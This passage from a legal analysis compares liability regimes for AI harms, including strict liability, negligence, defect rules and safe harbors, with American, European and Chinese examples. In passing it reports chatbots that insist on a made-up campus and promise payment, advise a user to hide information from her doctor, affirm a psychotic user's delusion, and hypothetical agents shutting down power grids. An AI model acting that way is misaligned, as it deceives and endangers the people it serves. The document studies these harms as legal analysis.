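According to the Future of Life Institute, frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto business customers who have little ability to test the model. The Act voids clauses that require these customers to reimburse the developer, and it bars developers from using their terms of service to limit victims' claims or force victims into arbitration. But the Act doesn't control prices. In Tsoy's model, a provider that becomes liable in its customers' place recovers the cost through higher access fees. If that happened here, customers would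 still pay for ordinary, predictable losses.

The Act includes neither of Weil's remedies for companies that can't pay, which are mandatory insurance and punitive damages for near misses. A large developer could pay for a disaster close to the $1 billion threshold, but the Act doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem for a $1 trillion one. Weil made the same criticism of Anthropic's proposal to impose liability only after an actual catastrophe.

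### A5607: a rule for everyday injuries

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would cover chatbots of every size and has no minimum number of victims. Legislators introduced it on October 5, 2026, and the Assembly's public safety committee approved it two weeks later, five to one, with one abstention. As of November 17, it was waiting in the Appropriations Committee (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Both chambers and the governor would still have to approve it.

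The bill copies much of its text from *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law by three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. The model law requires providers to make sure that their chatbots injure nobody. A provider must pay for any injury that its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care" or never dealt with the user directly. The model law also treats chatbots as products in product liability cases. Giella confirms that A5607 would also hold careful providers liable.

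How strict the clause is depends on whether courts read a defect requirement into it. It closely follows section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the basis of modern American product liability. Like the clause, that section makes even a careful seller liable to people who bought nothing from it, but only if the product was defective. The model bill doesn't mention a defect, so read literally, it makes a provider pay whenever its chatbot causes an injury, even if nobody could have built a safer one. A court might instead decide that the requirement still applies because the bill calls chatbots products.

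Some supporters' explanations fit the milder reading. Winters and colleagues compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open, both of which are defective. According to *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026), the chair of the New Jersey committee, Joe Danielsen, described the bill as ensuring that providers take care not to cause injury. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), the law professor Mark Geistfeld argues that existing product law also doesn't impose automatic liability. Consumers who have been adequately warned don't expect a product to be risk-free, so Geistfeld concludes that an injury caused by AI doesn't by itself prove a malfunction.

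The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, contains nearly the same clause. It adds that chatbots are products for strict liability "as other product liability actions," wording that makes it easier to argue that a plaintiff must show a defect. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, opposes the Illinois bill and says its core error is classifying AI systems as products.

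The model bill defines its other terms broadly. A chatbot is any automated system that produces information in a way that simulates conversation, and a provider is anyone who creates, distributes or makes one available. In the pharmacy case, both the model's provider and the pharmacy would be liable. The father is a user, but his child never used the app. The definition of a user, "any natural person, regardless of age," doesn't require the person to have used the chatbot, so the child's right to sue would depend on how literally a court reads it. The bill doesn't define injury, so it's unclear whether someone who lost their savings after bad advice could sue.

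### Which outputs each bill would reach

The table applies the two bills to the same events. It assumes that the plaintiff can prove the output caused the harm, that A5607 doesn't require a defect, and that only people who used the chatbot count as users.

| Event | ARCH Act | A5607 |
|---|---|---|
| A user dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | Only if the developer's models caused at least 99 other deaths that year, or passed another threshold | Yes |
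| A small company's customer-service bot gives advice that injures a customer | No, unless the bot runs on a frontier developer's model and the harm passes a threshold | Yes, and the small company itself is liable |
| A frontier model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 300 strangers | Yes | No, because the victims were not users |
| A frontier model working as an agent shuts down a regional power grid | Yes | Probably not, because there may be no conversation and no injured user |
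| A chatbot falsely accuses a stranger of a crime | No | No |

The bills overlap mainly where a large developer's chatbot injures hundreds of its own users. They also need different justifications. A customer-service bot is not abnormally dangerous in the way dynamite is, so the argument from abnormal danger supports only the ARCH Act. The case for A5607 has to rest on the more general claims that a company will prevent more injuries if it has to pay for them, and that it can bear the cost better than the injured person.

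### Two objections from existing law

One objection is that AI is becoming too common to count as abnormally dangerous. Giella cites a 2025 Rutgers University study in which 57% of New Jersey residents had used ChatGPT at least once. Supporters reply that developing frontier models is uncommon even though many people use AI, and the Future of Life Institute emphasizes that only a small number of companies develop them. The *Restatement (Second)* offers some support, because its commentary treats blasting as uncommon on the grounds that few people do it, even though much construction depends on it.

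The later *Restatement (Third)* is less helpful to them. Its commentary gives the example of a company that supplies electricity to most buildings in a town. Although only one company runs the wires, they reach most buildings, so the activity is in common use and strict liability does not apply. A chatbot that most people use looks more like the power company than the blaster. A court could still treat an unreleased or tightly restricted model differently, but for popular chatbots the objection is strong under current doctrine. It is much weaker against a statute such as the ARCH Act, which declares the activity abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to apply the test. Shavell's 2018 article also argues that limiting strict liability to uncommon activities was a mistake.

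Courts also rarely apply the doctrine to companies that merely sell something dangerous, such as the manufacturer of the dynamite that a strictly liable blaster uses. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a chemical maker whose product had leaked from its leased railroad car. The court explained that making a product is not abnormally dangerous merely because the product becomes dangerous when someone handles it later. The same reasoning seems to apply to a developer whose model someone else uses to build a weapon.

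The comparison is weaker for a hosted model, because the provider keeps control during every exchange, whereas a dynamite maker loses control when the product leaves the factory. It is also weaker when the system itself goes wrong, as in Weil's clinical trial, since nobody downstream chose the harmful act. Weil also distinguishes AI from guns, whose makers Congress shielded from most such suits in 2005. He argues that nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards that block some harmful uses and leave the useful ones.

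These replies give a legislature reasons to treat AI developers differently from other sellers. They are less likely to persuade a court that must follow earlier cases, especially when the harm comes from a criminal's misuse of downloaded weights. A5607 avoids this difficulty because it relies on product liability, which courts developed for sellers.

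## The case for liability only where there is fault or a defect

Many critics of strict liability would make providers pay for harm only if the victim shows that the provider was careless or that its product was less safe than the law requires. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends carelessness as the main test. He argues that strict liability is especially unsuited to general-purpose models, because millions of people use the same model for purposes that its developer can't list in advance.

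### A coding lesson, a medicine dose and a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and steals the money. Under a general rule of strict liability, the provider would have to compensate the victim. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would reject that result, since the provider only released a model that teaches well.

Ramakrishnan makes the same point about a developer that gives a university a copy of its weights. The university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. He would hold the university liable, and the developer only if it had reason to expect carelessness. The developer of a self-driving system only has to think about driving, whereas the developer of a general model would have to foresee and insure against misuse in every field.

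In his medication example, a developer must decide how readily its model should say which doses of a common drug are unsafe, when some people who ask may want to hurt themselves. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would have reason to make the model "clam up far more often than is desirable." Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the information was unjustified, so its financial interest would match the public's.

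In the last example, a chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and the patient dies. Ramakrishnan could accept liability without proof of fault if the chatbot had made up plainly false information. He objects to such liability for every reasonable suggestion that turns out to be wrong, because providers would then hold back tools that help with diagnosis. Doctors, too, generally owe damages for a wrong diagnosis only if they were careless.

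The coding example is a weak objection to the bills in the last section, because neither would make the provider repay the stolen money. The ARCH Act covers only catastrophes, and New Jersey's A5607 covers injuries to users. The other two examples are direct objections to A5607 if courts read it literally, because a patient who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms is a user.

Ramakrishnan objects on different grounds to strict liability limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but it is unclear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated software does, or one that finds them only in simple software. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, which a court would weigh anyway under negligence. Once attackers have such models, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers, but a strictly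 liable developer would pay for the attacks its model assisted without earning anything for those it helped stop.

### Whether subsidies can fix the problem

These arguments rely on benefits that the provider can't collect. Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and add subsidies to address this. Weil, answering a Lawfare article by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, argues that letting developers leave some of their costs with victims is already a subsidy, and a badly targeted one. Grants, tax credits and prizes could go to the kinds of AI development that benefit other people, and Congress already spends billions of dollars this way.

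Ramakrishnan replies that such payments don't affect whether a developer answers a particular request. As with the research grant in the worked example, a developer would still refuse to provide code that is probably for a harmless purpose but could injure someone, and it would keep its funding. A subsidy tied to particular answers would take great expertise to design, and he doubts that any legislature will create one soon. Until then, he argues, courts should not choose a liability rule as if the subsidy existed.

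He also considers having the government reimburse developers who lose a lawsuit. This would in effect be a compensation fund for AI injuries, and he sees little sense in making people win a tort case before they can claim from it.

Ramakrishnan is right about the incentive, but he doesn't answer Weil's complaint about who pays. Under negligence, an injured child's family still bears the loss so that everyone else can have cheap answers. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between victim and company, partly because he thinks both the law and ordinary moral opinion are divided on it. A legislature that chose negligence to protect useful answers would still have to decide whether to help that family some other way.

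The loss from choosing negligence depends on how much danger remains when providers take reasonable care. Shavell favors strict liability for dangerous activities, but points out that it can't reduce a risk much further if ordinary care has already made it small. With the drug-database check, the remaining harm was half a cent per answer, so a stricter rule could prevent little more. The case for negligence is much weaker when a model stays dangerous after every known precaution, as Weil fears advanced models will.

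Shavell also argues that negligence gives victims a reason to take precautions that no court would examine, such as a pedestrian wearing reflective clothing at night. For the father, this would mean checking the dose in a second source. Shavell expects this advantage to be small when people risk bodily injury, because they already want to avoid it. That assumes they know about the risk, and someone who trusts a chatbot's confident answer may not.

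### Letting a jury infer carelessness

A negligence claim can fail because the plaintiff can't show what the provider did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to make carelessness easier to prove. Under this doctrine, if the plaintiff shows that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge must let the jury decide whether the provider was careless. The jury may find that it was, even if the plaintiff offers no expert testimony or internal documents. The provider can still present its tests and safeguards as evidence that it took care. In a stronger version, the provider would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

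The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness usually causes. In *Escola v. Coca Cola* (1944), the California Supreme Court applied the rule in favor of a waitress after an exploding bottle cut her hand. She had no way of knowing what had gone wrong at the bottling plant.

Ramakrishnan suggests that a malfunction could be defined as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, that violates clear safety expectations, or that contradicts the developer's intentions for the model. His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that agrees with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him. He contrasts these with a chatbot that tells a lawyer researching AI liability how high the nearby bridges are.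 If the lawyer later uses that information to kill himself, the answer alone would not show that the provider was careless.

The doctrine would probably help the parents in the pharmacy case, because a dose several times too high is plainly wrong. It would help the Wan family less with the length of the taper, because the drug's label allows a 25-day taper. They would have a better chance with their allegation that ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor.

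One objection to strict liability is that plaintiffs who don't have to prove fault have less reason to investigate the company, so the public learns less. Ramakrishnan answers that plaintiffs will still look for evidence of bad conduct because it can increase their damages. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan adds that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts, since many independent testers used to work at the AI companies and depend on them for access to models.

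Under the doctrine, the plaintiff must still prove that the carelessness caused the injury, which Weil considers especially hard with opaque models. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital's pharmacy told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to show that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The court upheld an award, reasoning that an overdose is careless because it makes such harm more likely.

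Some victims would lose in court even if they could clearly prove carelessness. American negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a duty to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Even with these changes, he considers lawsuits insufficient and wants regulation that applies before harm occurs, partly because fear of liability can discourage companies from investigating their own models' risks.

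### An invented university campus in Hangzhou

A Chinese court has applied a fault rule to a chatbot's false answer. In June 2025, a man asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus was real. After he presented evidence, it said it would pay him ¥100,000 (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. He sued there for ¥9,999.

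The court rejected the claim and announced on December 29, 2025 that its judgment was final. It has not published the full judgment, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) summarizes the reasoning from the court's notice. The promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person, the company had not used it to make such an offer, and the user could not reasonably rely on it.

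The court treated the chatbot as a service, partly because Chinese regulations on generative AI use that word. It also reasoned that a chatbot's answers, unlike products, have no standardized, stable quality that anyone could inspect. Product liability therefore did not apply, and the user had to prove fault. The court added that strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hinder innovation.

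The court then found that the company had taken enough care. It had put notices about AI-generated content on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places in the app. It had also completed the security filings and assessments required by the government, and showed that it used several layers of safeguards to improve reliability. Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but the court did not read them as requiring every answer to be correct.

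The ruling is a weak guide to cases of serious injury, because the user lost nothing. Sixth Tone reports that the false information did not affect his later decisions, which would have been reason enough to dismiss the case. According to CTILS, the court also said that services for healthcare, counseling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards, and that providers must give conspicuous warnings when a professional question involves someone's safety. A general notice on the welcome page might therefore not protect the provider of a pharmacy's dosing app from liability.

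Chinese providers sometimes lose under a fault rule. The lawyer Ivy Liang describes cases in which platforms let users upload pictures of the superhero Ultraman to train models that then generated lookalikes. The courts held the platforms liable for contributing to copyright infringement. Liang concludes that courts expect more of a provider that has more control and earns more from the use.

### Europe's defect rule

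By contrast, the European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and its preamble names AI systems. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

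A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, what its makers say about it, and whether it can keep learning after release. For a hosted model, they can also consider its safety after release, because the provider still controls it. A provider can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after release if the provider caused it through an update or by failing to supply a necessary safety update.

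In the pharmacy case, the parents could sue the pharmacy as the maker of the app, and the model's provider as the maker of a component if the model made the app defective. They would not have to prove carelessness. If they made a plausible case, the court could order either company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The directive also lets them rely on several presumptions, which the companies can try to rebut.

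| What the parents show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose the evidence it was required to | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
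| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The point that is likely but too hard to prove |

The presumption about obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine but is stronger than his milder version, under which a jury could hear about the malfunction and still find for the provider. A European court must presume a defect unless the provider disproves it.

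The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or damage to reputation. The man in Hangzhou would therefore have had no claim under it, even if he had traveled to the nonexistent campus. Providers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove that defense.

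A provider might also argue that a wrong dose is not a product at all. The directive's preamble says information is not a product, and the EU's top court reached a similar conclusion about the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The parents would answer that their complaint is about software that generates dangerous doses, not a printed sentence, and the directive doesn't settle which description is right.

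A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to help victims with other losses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European who loses money after bad advice from a chatbot must therefore rely on national law, usually by proving fault or breach of contract.

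### Two American bills

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question for AI systems. It would create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other claims. Companies that deploy a system would be liable mainly if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it, so in the pharmacy case most of the risk would fall on the model's provider.

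Besides the ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute has a model bill for US states, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Under this bill, the victim must show that the model was defective, though harmful outputs are treated as the product of the model even if nobody foresaw them. The bill has no minimum number of victims. It covers any model that can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause a death or severe psychological harm without meaningful human control. That may include most general-purpose chatbots, despite the word "frontier" in the title.

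Once the victim does so, developers, distributors and deployers are jointly liable to the extent that each helped cause the harm. A developer can avoid liability if someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, but routine fine-tuning doesn't count. The original developer in Ramakrishnan's university example would remain in the case, and its liability would depend on whether the model was defective.

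Tsalidis also lists factors courts should consider when deciding whether a model is defective. These include whether a person could have stopped it in time, how thoroughly the developer tested it, and how well the developer monitored it after release. Developers must keep records on these matters for at least six years. If they can't produce them, the court may assume that the missing records would have counted against them.

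### What counts as a defect in a model

A defect rule looks like a compromise, because it spares the victim from proving carelessness without making the provider pay for every injury. It is easiest to apply to manufactured goods. If one bottle in a million has a crack, a court can compare it with the others, or with the maker's specifications, and find a manufacturing defect even if the maker was careful. If every bottle has the same weak neck, the court has to judge the design instead.

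Like the cracked bottle, a wrong dose is a rare failure among a million good answers. But everyone uses the same weights, so there is no faulty copy to compare with a sound one. Ramakrishnan concludes that such failures probably aren't manufacturing defects. In the example without the database check, the result would depend on whether the court treated each answer or the whole model as the product. If it judged each answer separately, the provider would have to pay for every wrong dose and would refuse to answer, as under strict liability. The court would award nothing, as under negligence, if it judged the whole model, because it would find that the model's benefits outweighed its risks.

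Judging the whole model is also difficult because nobody designs the weights directly; training finds them through automated trial and error. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury can sensibly compare alternative designs when the complaint is that the company tested too little or that its staff ignored warnings about a user. This objection is weaker when people chose the feature at fault, such as an instruction to please the user or the lack of a database check. For example, a jury can easily understand that the pharmacy's app should have looked up the dose.

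Tsalidis addresses the problem by including testing and monitoring in the definition of a defect. The rule then covers more failures, but the court has to judge the company's conduct, much as it would in a negligence case. The record-keeping requirement may help plaintiffs more than the "defect" label does.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are something like specifications. They describe how the companies' models should behave, and a court could treat a clear departure as a defect. But if that were the only test, a company could reduce its liability by writing a vaguer document. Ramakrishnan's definition of a malfunction partly prevents this by also considering what a careful developer would have intended.

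A court could also compare error rates. Ramakrishnan points out that comparing a diagnostic model with doctors stops working once most doctors use the same model, and that a general household assistant has no obvious human equivalent. He raises these problems against rules that would treat the model itself as negligent, but they also apply when a court decides whether a model is defective. Errors about medicine doses are easier to judge, because a court can check the model's answers against a drug database.

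The European test, which is based on the safety people are entitled to expect, avoids some of these problems. It also protects bystanders better than American tests that focus on consumers. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the maker of the fertilizer in the bomb, partly because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. European judges will still have to decide how often a person is entitled to expect a chatbot to be right. Under the directive's preamble, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so notices like those in the Hangzhou app would not be enough.

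## The case for safe harbors and immunity

Under negligence and defect rules, a provider finds out whether it did enough only after someone has been hurt and a court has reviewed its choices. Some lawmakers and AI companies favor a safe harbor, which would set out the duties in advance and protect any provider that meets them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng and others would place liability only on the people who use a general-purpose model or build applications with it, and would protect the company that made the model regardless of the precautions it took.

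### Duties a provider can read in advance

As in the dosing example, legal fees and mistaken verdicts can make even a careful provider refuse useful answers. Two juries can hear the same evidence about a chatbot's testing and reach opposite verdicts. A safe harbor replaces part of the jury's judgment with a checklist. If the checklist requires a company to publish its test results, a judge can confirm from a dated web page that it did, and can dismiss the suit before the legal fees grow.

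A safe harbor can also affect what companies disclose. A company that publishes a failed test gives future plaintiffs evidence against it, which is one reason to avoid testing at all. If publishing test results earned protection from liability, the company's lawyers would have a reason to encourage disclosure.

Small firms may gain the most from early dismissal, because a large company can afford to fight a lawsuit for years, while a start-up could go bankrupt defending a case it would eventually have won. This benefit depends on the safe harbor's conditions being cheap to meet. Any firm can post a document online, but an outside audit may cost a ten-person firm nearly as much as it costs a much larger one.

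Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, announcing a federal bill in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), said that differences in state liability rules discourage investment in AI for doctors, lawyers and engineers. Policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *In The News* from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, called a federal standard that shields developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind.

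A safe harbor based on a checklist gives developers less certainty than its supporters assume, because the main bills also withdraw protection from reckless developers. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A plaintiff can allege it and request the company's internal messages, and a jury may then have to decide what the engineers knew.

### Motors, blenders and bombs

Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team, opposed California's SB 1047 in his newsletter *The Batch* in 2024. He compared a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers had to pay whenever someone used a motor to cause harm, he argued, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and the public would lose beneficial products along with harmful ones. It is easier to decide what makes a blender safe than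 what makes a motor safe for every possible purpose.

In the pharmacy case, this approach would make the pharmacy, rather than the model's provider, responsible for the dosing app. This would not necessarily make the model less safe, because a pharmacy that expects to pay for wrong doses has reason to compare models, connect the drug database and pay extra for accuracy. This fits Tsoy's result that safety changes little when liability moves between companies that can pay.

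The approach also protects AI companies less than it might seem to. The Wan family, for example, could still sue OpenAI as the maker of the ChatGPT application. The protection matters most to companies that sell model access to other businesses or publish their model weights.

Shielding the provider from liability works badly when nobody further down the chain can pay. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the terrorist is liable, but the victims will collect almost nothing and the provider has no financial reason to make the next attempt harder. Weil's point about guns also applies here, because a developer can train a model to refuse some dangerous requests, whereas a motor works the same in a bomb as in a blender.

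The comparison doesn't support complete immunity either. A motor maker isn't liable when someone uses its motor in a bomb, but it is liable if a defective motor overheats and burns down a kitchen. A model that gives the wrong medicine dose is more like the defective motor. Ng's argument is persuasive when people misuse a model that works, but much weaker when the model itself makes a mistake.

### SB 3444: protection above 100 victims

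Illinois legislators considered a very broad conditional shield in 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill better known as SB 3444, developers of the largest models could avoid liability for "critical harms." A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model must also have caused or materially enabled it in one of two ways:

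- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it, where the crime requires intent, recklessness or negligence

If an AI agent shut down a city's hospitals on its own and 100 patients died, the developer might be shielded from liability. If a hacker directed the same attack step by step, the shield would not apply and the families could sue under ordinary law. The parents in the pharmacy case could also sue, since one injured child is far below the shield's threshold.

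As a result, if a developer's carelessness helped someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 90 people and did little other damage, the victims' families could sue the developer, but they could not if the attack killed 100. The ARCH Act would do almost the opposite, making developers pay for disasters of this size even without proof of fault.

The definition of critical harm doesn't require a single incident, so a developer might argue that the deaths of 100 separate chatbot users count as one, if a person would commit a crime by encouraging them to hurt themselves. A court might reject that argument, but if it succeeded, the bill would block many of the everyday claims it seems to allow.

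The bill's shield covers only companies that have trained, or started training, at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. A start-up that builds on someone else's model would not qualify, so the argument that immunity spares small firms doesn't support this bill.

### What the developer had to publish

SB 3444 would protect a developer that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and that published two documents. One is a safety and security protocol, which summarizes:

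- how the company tests for critical harms and which results would count as dangerous
- what it does to reduce the danger
- whether and how it uses outside evaluators
- how it secures unreleased weights and monitors models that it deploys itself
- how it decides that a model needs further assessment

The other is a transparency report for each release that summarizes the test results and the steps taken in response. The developer may redact trade secrets from both.

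The company must also have followed its protocol before releasing the model, but the bill doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A company could state in its protocol that it uses no outside evaluators and still meet the requirement. It also doesn't have to keep following the protocol after release, so a company that later neglected the monitoring it had described could keep its protection unless a court found it reckless. A company can skip both documents for a new model if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capability or risk from one it has already evaluated.

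Under the bill, a developer that has produced a similar protocol can qualify in two other ways. It can agree to follow the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models. Or it can sign an agreement that lets a US federal agency examine its models, test them for dangers such as cyberattacks, and publish information about models already released. The developer must certify the federal agreement to the state's attorney general, but it doesn't have to pass the agency's tests or fix any problems they uncover.

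### OpenAI, Anthropic and the law Illinois passed

OpenAI backed SB 3444. Company spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach reduces serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Caitlin Niedermeyer, also of OpenAI, testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. The bill would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

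Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." "All" is an exaggeration, since the shield did not cover smaller harms or reckless conduct.

Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. Munis writes that it would hold developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress. The bill itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, is narrower. It would require large companies to publish and follow safety plans, and bar the largest developers from deploying a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general could seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier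 developer and $50,000 for a large chatbot provider. An injured child's family would gain no new right to damages, but a court could treat a broken safety duty as evidence of negligence, which might help the family's case.

SB 3444 never reached a vote. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline several times and returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. OpenAI endorsed this law too, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws," according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

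SB 315 requires much of what SB 3444 would have rewarded. From 2028, developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2027, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

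The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does not protect developers from damages in return for complying. It gives victims no new right to sue over violations, but it states that it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law." A family could still sue a developer for negligence or a defective product after a disaster, even if the developer had passed every audit.

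### Two meanings of "safe harbor"

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as containing a safe harbor, which lets a developer comply with the Illinois law by meeting an equivalent federal standard. The state emergency management agency must first designate that standard, which has to be at least roughly as demanding as the Illinois law on incident reports, catastrophic risks and independent audits. A developer that chooses this option but fails to meet the federal standard also violates the Illinois law.

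Suppose a developer follows the federal standard perfectly and its model still helps someone kill 100 people. The clause would protect the developer from a state fine for failing to file a separate Illinois framework, but not from lawsuits by the victims' families. Under SB 3444, an agreement with a federal agency could have blocked those lawsuits.

In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI had asked California for something similar to the Illinois clause. It wanted the state to count federal and international frameworks as compliance with its own law. The blog post *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025) called the request "regulatory arbitrage," meaning an attempt to choose the weakest available rules. Illinois limited that risk by accepting only equivalent federal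 standards, though the protection depends on how strictly the agency judges equivalence.

### The RISE Act: more disclosure for a narrower shield

Senator Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would require developers to disclose more than SB 3444 would. It covers only mistakes that occur when licensed professionals use AI in their work for clients. The bill (U.S. Senate, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025) would require a developer to publish a model card before deployment, which is a technical document describing the model's training data sources, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards.

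The developer must also publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the hidden system prompt, any constitution used in training, and the guidance given to people who rated the model's answers. It can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The developer must give professionals clear documentation of the model's known failures and the tasks it suits.

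These duties continue after release. The developer has 30 days to update its documents when it deploys a new version or discovers a new and serious kind of failure. If it misses the deadline and the omission later causes an injury, it loses its immunity for that injury. It never has immunity for reckless or willful misconduct.

Suppose the father in the pharmacy case had asked a pharmacist, who consulted a chatbot and passed on its wrong dose. The chatbot's developer would be immune if it met the Act's conditions, even from state-law claims. The pharmacist would still owe the family reasonable care and might carry insurance. If the father had used the chatbot himself, the Act would not protect the developer.

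The Act combines Ng's idea of placing responsibility downstream of the model's developer with an obligation on the developer. Shifting responsibility to professionals makes some sense because they are better placed than ordinary users to catch errors. However, a pharmacist may miss a subtle error that any careful pharmacist would have missed. The patient's family could then recover damages from neither the pharmacist nor the developer, even if the developer could easily have prevented the error.

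The conditions could also be hard for small firms to meet. The Act treats a company that sells an AI product under its own name as a developer, even if another company built the model. A start-up selling a legal research tool may not have its supplier's training constitution or instructions to raters, so it couldn't publish them.

### SB 813: from a shield to a piece of evidence

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. These organizations would have had to check that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defense unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

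That defense would have protected businesses and users as well as developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee warned that businesses would have reason not to look for dangers, since ignorance would help them show that any harm was unintentional.

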